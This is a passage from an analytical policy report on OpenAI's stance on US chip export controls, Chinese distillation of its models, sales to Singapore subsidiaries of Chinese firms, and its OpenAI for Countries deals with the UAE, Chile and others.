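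OpenAI has the account records needed to support this accusation, but it lacked such evidence for its claims about subsidy and control. It is also an interested party. Anthropic said the same month that DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers had used thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy its models' abilities. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported.

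Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped China. One US official told Reuters in November 2026 that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The complaint is in tension with OpenAI's position on copyright. In the March submission, Lehane defended training on copyrighted work without permission, arguing that models learn patterns from it and do not reproduce it. DeepSeek could make a similar argument about learning from OpenAI's answers. OpenAI can reply that its customers agree not to use its outputs to build competing models, whereas an author whose book is in a training set has made no agreement with OpenAI. That is a real legal difference, but it makes distillation look more like a breach of contract than the theft OpenAI's language suggests.

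Distillation also limits what chip controls can achieve. A developer short of chips can reduce the computing it needs by training on a stronger model's outputs, which it can get over the internet. To prevent that, the company selling access has to know who its customers are.

### Sales to Chinese companies in Singapore

In July 2026 the Financial Times found that OpenAI and Google were supplying advanced AI services to Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Both companies confirmed this, according to *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026). All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's "1260H" list of firms that the US government accuses of ties to the Chinese military. The sales were legal because the list does not bar private American companies from doing business with the firms on it.

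These sales to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies are much harder to reconcile with the Tier III ban that OpenAI had proposed. Read literally, the ban applies to countries, and a company registered in Singapore is not in China. OpenAI had blocked access from within China since 2024, so it could say it was following the ban. But the purpose of the ban was to deny China the technology, and a parent company in China controls its foreign subsidiaries. If Alibaba can buy the technology through an office in Singapore, the ban mostly affects Chinese customers too small to have a foreign office.

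OpenAI recognised this problem when it wrote about data centres, where it suggested making Tier I corporate control a condition, which is a test of ownership. It proposed no such test for customers who buy access to models. The US government has applied an ownership test to chips since 2023, when BIS extended its licence requirements to the foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China. Anthropic adopted one for its models in September 2025, when it barred companies majority-owned by Chinese entities wherever they operate. Such a test was therefore practical well before the Financial Times published its findings.

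Alibaba's presence among the buyers is particularly awkward. Its Qwen models compete with OpenAI's, and two months later the security agencies named it in their advisory on distillation. Neither fact shows that anyone used the Singapore accounts for distillation, but OpenAI was selling access to a company with an obvious motive to copy its models while asking Congress for help against Chinese copying.

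### Chip controls from March 2025 to November 2026

On chips, OpenAI began with a firm position, its March 2025 call for "strict export controls" on Tier III countries.

Sam Altman sounded much less convinced in August 2025, when he told reporters, including CNBC's, that export controls alone were unlikely to hold China back. He said the government might restrict the wrong thing, and China could build its own chip factories or find other workarounds. He was not calling for the controls to be lifted, and doubting that they are enough is consistent with supporting them. Still, his remarks gave opponents a useful quotation from the head of a company that officially supported the controls.

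On 27 October Lehane sent the White House another set of proposals, in which he asked it to loosen some export rules. He wanted BIS and the State Department's defence trade office to give general permission for "exports" and "deemed exports" connected with AI safety work in sensitive fields such as chemical and biological weapons. A deemed export occurs when a company shares controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States. Without that permission, OpenAI might need a licence before a vetted foreign employee could test whether a model gives dangerous help with weapons.

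*OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia* (Stan, 2026) lists this request as a sign that OpenAI's position had softened, but the request is poor evidence of that because it has nothing to do with selling chips to China. Stronger evidence is that Lehane did not ask for tighter chip controls. He described competition with China mainly as a race to generate electricity, noting that China had added 429 gigawatts of capacity in 2024 and the United States 51, and he asked for 100 gigawatts a year.

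By June 2026, OpenAI had reduced its discussion of export controls to one line. In a proposed federal framework for AI, it called on the government to "strengthen export controls" and did not name China, according to Stan. On 20 October, Politico reported that OpenAI had stopped pushing for strict limits on chip sales to China, citing congressional aides and lobbyists with direct knowledge of the company's position. One aide said OpenAI officials "were with us on this" but had become "a bit more fuzzy".

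OpenAI's policy was unclear even to some of its staff. According to The Information's *How Nvidia Uses Its Soft Power to Influence Customers and Shape Policy*, Noam Brown, a senior research scientist, posted a news story about the company's changing stance in a company Slack channel and asked, "What is our policy on chip exports?"

The timing mattered because supporters of tighter controls planned to attach them to the annual defence bill after the November midterm elections. Members of Congress had proposed several measures since 2025:

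- The GAIN AI Act would make chipmakers offer controlled chips to American buyers before selling them to China. The administration urged Congress to reject it, as Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025) reported.
- The Secure and Feasible Exports Act would halt licences for more powerful chips to China and other adversaries for at least 30 months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Block Nvidia From Selling Top AI Chips to China* (2025).
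- The AI OVERWATCH Act, introduced by Representative Brian Mast, would give congressional committees time to review and block chip licences, much as they can with arms sales.
- The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to carry security features that help keep them from reaching China. Companies that track sensitive shipments backed it in June 2026, according to Perlo (2026), in *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*.

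Anthropic supported several of the chip bills and in September 2026 left a technology trade group that was trying to soften them. About three weeks after the Politico story, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was supporting an effort in Congress to restrict China's access to AI chips, according to *OpenAI unterstützt Kongress-Initiative gegen Chip-Exporte nach China* (Seyfferth, 2026).

### Nvidia, the president and OpenAI's silence

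Nvidia, which was fighting the proposed restrictions, had become one of OpenAI's most important backers. It finalised a $30 billion equity investment in OpenAI in February 2026. In August it agreed to be the only chip supplier at a data centre that OpenAI will lease in Ohio, and to guarantee up to $105 billion for the first phase. OpenAI needs Nvidia's chips and money, so it has good reason not to lobby against Nvidia's sales.

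The dates fit this explanation only partly. Altman voiced his doubts in August 2025, a month before Nvidia announced that it intended to invest in OpenAI. OpenAI depended on Nvidia's chips by then, but it had also depended on them in March, when it asked for strict controls. The investment may have kept OpenAI quiet in 2026, but it does not easily explain why the company began to waver.

Politico's sources put more weight on the president. "There is no appetite to challenge the president at this moment," one lobbyist said. The administration had come to favour selling some advanced chips to China. According to Lawfare, it reasoned that sales would bring revenue to American chipmakers and a 25 percent tariff to the Treasury, instead of leaving the market to Chinese suppliers. The administration had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing objected and none had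 bought a chip by mid-May 2026, according to Brookings.

OpenAI was willing to disagree with the White House on other subjects, and *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (Farrell, 2026) reported one example in June. If OpenAI avoided a fight over chips, it was probably because that fight would have set it against both the president and its supplier. Politico's sources also had their own interests, since aides who wanted OpenAI's help could pressure it by complaining to a reporter.

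OpenAI did not retract its March 2025 position in the later documents, and the line in its June framework still favours stronger controls. More charitably, the company may have moved on to subjects it cared about more, such as electricity. But its position does little to help other supporters of stronger controls if the company won't argue for it when a vote is near.

The events of November partly test these explanations. OpenAI spoke up even though Nvidia still held its stake and its Ohio contract, but the politics had changed by then. IANS's *US senators push tougher China AI chip curbs* (2026) reported on 11 November that senior lawmakers from both parties were pressing for tighter controls, citing allegations involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Many Republicans were signalling support for a bill, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges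 to Go After Chip Export Controls*. EconoTimes' *Johnson Backs U.S. Curbs on Chip Sales to China Amid AI Rivalry* (2026) reported on 13 November that House Speaker Mike Johnson also backed restrictions.

This sequence favours the political explanation, although the allegations may also have weakened Nvidia's influence over its customers. OpenAI supported controls when they looked likely to pass and fell silent when supporting them meant opposing the president. Within a week of its return, the administration had itself tightened some controls through the BIS rule of 19 November on remote access. That rule covers rented computing power, so it does not clearly apply to sales of finished models, such as OpenAI's sales in Singapore.

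## OpenAI for Countries and the supply of AI to partner governments

OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries on 7 May 2025, six days before the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the diffusion rule. The programme offers to help foreign governments build data centres and use OpenAI's models. It is part of Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data centre project with SoftBank and Oracle. Stargate's first campus is in Abilene, Texas, and OpenAI said many countries had asked for something similar.

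### The terms of the exchange

In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2025) offered partner governments:

- help with building secure data centres on their own soil, to support national control over data;
- a version of ChatGPT adapted to the local language and culture, for uses such as healthcare and education;
- security and safety controls that OpenAI would keep improving as its models advanced;
- a national start-up fund, with capital from local investors and from OpenAI.

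In return, the partner would help pay for the infrastructure and invest in expanding Stargate. OpenAI did not give prices or say how much it would put into the start-up funds. It aimed for ten projects with individual countries or regions in the first phase.

OpenAI gains customers abroad and foreign capital for its American data centres. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* called global expansion one key to making the company's massive investments pay off. The US government is in effect a third party to each deal, because it can use export controls to decide where OpenAI's technology goes.

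Lehane told Axios there was "a window" to get much of the world to build on democratic AI before countries had to choose between that and autocratic AI. He defended the investment requirement in an op-ed for The Hill on 27 May, which QOSHE carries as *A false choice is threatening America's lead on AI* (2025). He argued that countries should invest both in themselves and in American AI infrastructure.

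The second half of that advice is harder to justify for the partner country. Money spent in Texas adds no computing power at home, although it may earn a financial return and some goodwill in Washington. Lehane's argument also depends on governments having only two suppliers to choose from. Tech Policy Press questioned whether countries that avoid Chinese firms have no adequate alternative to American ones.

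### The May 2025 security paper

Ten days after the launch, OpenAI published a short security paper in which it promised to protect its models with encryption, hardware security features and a "zero-trust" design, in which a network verifies every request for access. OpenAI would directly approve and monitor everyone with access to its models, information systems or intellectual property. It would also assess the risks of each new model before deploying it, since some models might be unsuitable for certain locations under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from AI.

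The table compares these promises with the conditions OpenAI had proposed to the White House in March.

| Condition proposed in March | Treatment in the May security paper |
|---|---|
| No work for Tier III militaries, intelligence services or human rights violators | None |
| No Chinese-made equipment or risky Chinese models | A general promise to invest against supply-chain risks |
| Corporate control by companies headquartered in Tier I | No rule on ownership, but OpenAI approves all access to its own technology |
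| Cybersecurity, protection of model weights and personnel checks | Detailed promises on model security and staff access |
| For Tier II buyers, technical protections against chip diversion | None specific to chips |

In March OpenAI asked the government to impose all these conditions on data centres abroad. In May, as a party to the deals, it publicly committed mainly to those that protect its own models. On chips, it said only that it was in contact with the agencies that oversee export controls. This division makes some sense, since BIS can attach conditions to a chip licence whatever OpenAI promises. But it means the security paper offers little reassurance that chips won't be diverted.

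### Stargate UAE

The programme's first deal was with the United Arab Emirates. On 15 May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, he and the UAE's president attended the unveiling of a planned five-gigawatt AI campus, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A week later, a group of companies announced Stargate UAE, the campus's first gigawatt.

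According to the official Emirati account, *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (mohamedbinzayed.ae, 2025), G42 is building the site, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it. Nvidia supplies the chips and Cisco the network security, and SoftBank is also a partner. The companies planned to switch on the first 200 megawatts in 2026. The analyst firm TrendForce estimated that this would take about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, Gulf Today (2025) reported.

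According to Middle East AI News' *US approves billions in Nvidia UAE sales*, the licences took months to negotiate, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, grew frustrated that chips could not ship until the UAE had settled its investments in the United States. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* reported that the first approvals covered only American companies with data centres in the UAE and excluded G42.

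G42 had to wait until November 2025 for the U.S. Department of Commerce to authorise it to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's G42 secures Nvidia chips but says needs far more* (2025) reported that this was enough for the first phase. On TrendForce's figures, however, 35,000 chips would use only about 68 of the 200 megawatts, so the remaining chips would have to come from later licences or from the American operators. The first shipment arrived by May 2026, according to UAE Preferred's *UAE Advances AI Ambitions with First Nvidia Chip Shipment* (2026).

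In return for this access, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Its access to chips also depends on a pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects, which Fortune (2025) called an outsized sum for a country with an annual GDP of about $540 billion.

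War then disrupted the plan. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and in April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target. By September Emirati officials were revising the plan. Four people told Reuters that the five-gigawatt campus would probably become a network of sites across the country, and that officials were considering adding air defences and building some of the facilities underground. Two people briefed on the plans expected the first phase to go ahead at its original site, near an air base that hosts American troops. G42 said work was progressing as planned, and OpenAI reported "good progress".

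As of 18 November 2026, *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, from the research group Epoch AI, listed the site as under construction, with no computing capacity running. Epoch projected that the first 200 megawatts would be operational in December 2026 and the full gigawatt in January 2028. Its latest satellite image was a year old, so the first date in particular is uncertain.

### Agreements without new chips

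OpenAI's other agreements under the programme vary so much that counting countries would be misleading. Chile joined on 17 November 2026 by signing a memorandum of understanding. *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the memorandum is non-binding and commits neither side to invest or buy anything. OpenAI and Chile's science ministry will explore using AI for paperwork, training civil servants and mentoring start-ups. Malta agreed in May 2026 to give its citizens free access to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of the chatbot.

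Neither agreement, as Constantin described it, requires new chips in the partner country. By contrast, the data centres OpenAI has discussed with Canada and the gigawatt of Stargate capacity it planned in India need local computing power. Canada was still a prospect in November, and George Osborne, the former British finance minister who runs the programme, had been courting its government.

Some software deals depend on earlier chip exports. In November 2026 Abu Dhabi signed four agreements with OpenAI, one of them for a system that helps officials check permit applications against government rules. The system runs on chips already inside the UAE, according to *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026).

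OpenAI originally described the programme as "formalized infrastructure collaborations". By that standard, Chile's agreement would not count towards the goal of ten projects. The looser approach lets poorer countries take part. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said in May 2025 that the company wanted to work with countries that could not afford data centres as large as the UAE's. "It's not just about having capital," he said (Fortune, 2025).

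OpenAI says the Commerce Department's American AI Exports Program, of which it is an "anchor partner", also backs Chile's agreement. The programme therefore promotes software and training as well as hardware.

### Negotiated deals and fixed quotas

OpenAI for Countries could look like an alternative to the diffusion rule, with negotiated deals replacing national quotas. The UAE stood to gain far more computing power from a negotiated deal. Epoch estimates that the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would equal about 253,000 H100 chips, five times the rule's basic three-year cap for a second-tier country. Companies that met the rule's security conditions could go well beyond the cap, so the rule might not have blocked this first phase. The full gigawatt, equal to about two million H100s, would have been much harder to fit within the rule's limits.

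But negotiation also brought back the case-by-case bargaining that the diffusion rule was meant to replace. The UAE had to negotiate its terms for months, when under the rule it could have looked up its allowance, and those terms included investments that do nothing to keep chips secure. A country with less money to invest in America might get worse terms for the same level of risk.

Export controls limit the programme more in some countries than in others. In the Gulf, and in the five countries that BIS added to its licence list in November 2026, OpenAI can help a government negotiate but cannot promise chips. Poland faces neither a cap nor the new licence requirement, so OpenAI's potential contribution there is capital, expertise and its models.

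Export controls may make OpenAI for Countries more attractive, because a government that could buy any number of chips directly from Nvidia would have less need of an American partner with good connections in Washington. OpenAI therefore has some commercial interest in a system that restricts chip exports but approves the company's own projects, although very strict controls would stop those projects.

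### Democratic principles in the UAE

Marietje Schaake, a fellow at Stanford University and former member of the European Parliament, criticised the programme in the Financial Times article *The US government has most to gain from 'OpenAI for countries'*. She wrote that its first partner, the UAE, was "far from a cradle of democracy". Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, gave the UAE 18 out of 100 and classed it as "Not Free". The US State Department has documented political prisoners and widespread censorship there.

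OpenAI can answer that its definition of democratic AI does not require elections. Lehane told Axios that the company wanted to protect "individual freedoms". The Abu Dhabi permit system fits that aim reasonably well, because officials make the final decisions and can trace each assessment to a rule. The deal also has a strategic defence, since the UAE gave up AI ties with China to get it.

The strategic defence, however, is about who supplies the technology and doesn't answer the objection about what the Emirati government might do with it. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. One of OpenAI's principles is to prevent governments from using AI to "amass control", but OpenAI did not explain in its launch announcement or its security paper how it would detect or stop a breach by a partner government. Its promised pre-deployment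 reviews apply a framework for severe risks from models, which may not cover ordinary political surveillance. On this point, Schaake's criticism is stronger than OpenAI's answer.

### The risk of diversion

The United States previously limited the UAE's access to advanced chips because of the UAE's close ties to China, and some of that concern remains. Smuggling chips out of Stargate UAE would be difficult, since they sit in racks of 72 at a site that American companies will help run. Remote access is a more serious risk because a Chinese customer could use the chips without moving them.

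Commerce made its November 2025 approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which BIS would monitor (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). The Emirati ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, has called the wider arrangement a new "Gold Standard" for security. Outsiders have had little means of checking that claim, and people familiar with the approvals declined to describe the specific conditions to Bloomberg (Hawkins, *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain*).

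The UAE's own interest may be the best reassurance that chips and computing power won't reach China. The UAE has received only a small part of the computing power it wants, and Washington could refuse further licences if either did. This incentive to comply will weaken as the campus fills up, though the UAE will still want newer chips.

### Dependence on Washington

Schaake's larger objection was that countries in the programme would become "captive to presidential policy priorities". In March 2025, Ukraine lost access to satellite images from the American company Maxar while the Trump administration was pressing it to negotiate with Russia. The chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court reportedly lost his Microsoft email account after American sanctions. Schaake argued that Washington would have even more leverage if it could turn off a country's AI.

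Schaake also doubted OpenAI's promise of data sovereignty. Under the Cloud Act of 2018, American authorities can use a warrant or subpoena to make American technology companies hand over data stored abroad. She called this a "critical backdoor". That is an exaggeration, since the authorities need a legal order and do not have standing access to the servers. But she was right that storing data locally does not put it beyond the reach of American law.

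Events have strengthened her main argument. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two of its models for several weeks. The action was not aimed at a foreign government, but it showed that Washington can cut off access to models as well as chips. OpenAI's security paper also supports her argument. If nobody can use OpenAI's models without its approval, the company can withdraw that approval, and the US government may be able to order it to. Partner governments should therefore worry about this control, even though it reassures Washington about theft.

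Kiril Evtimov, a G42 executive, defended Stargate UAE as "probably as sovereign as it will get" and said it was "always about balance". He has a point, because a country that rents overseas computing power from American companies is at least as exposed. Schaake overstated OpenAI's position when she wrote that it would own every layer of the technology. Epoch thinks G42 probably owns the chips at Stargate UAE. If OpenAI withdrew, G42 could in principle use them to run open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, but it would lose the most capable closed models and might struggle to get replacement chips.

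Governments that take only software face a milder version of the problem. *OpenAI en Chile* (2026), an opinion column in Chile's El Mostrador, warned that the rush to modernise the state could give OpenAI disproportionate influence over priorities that should be public decisions. Chile can still leave easily, because its memorandum is non-binding and it has its own AI plan, with 177 actions across 14 ministries. Leaving would become harder if ministries built their daily work around OpenAI's models. The UAE has more at stake, but it could withhold its promised investments if Washington threatened to cut it off.
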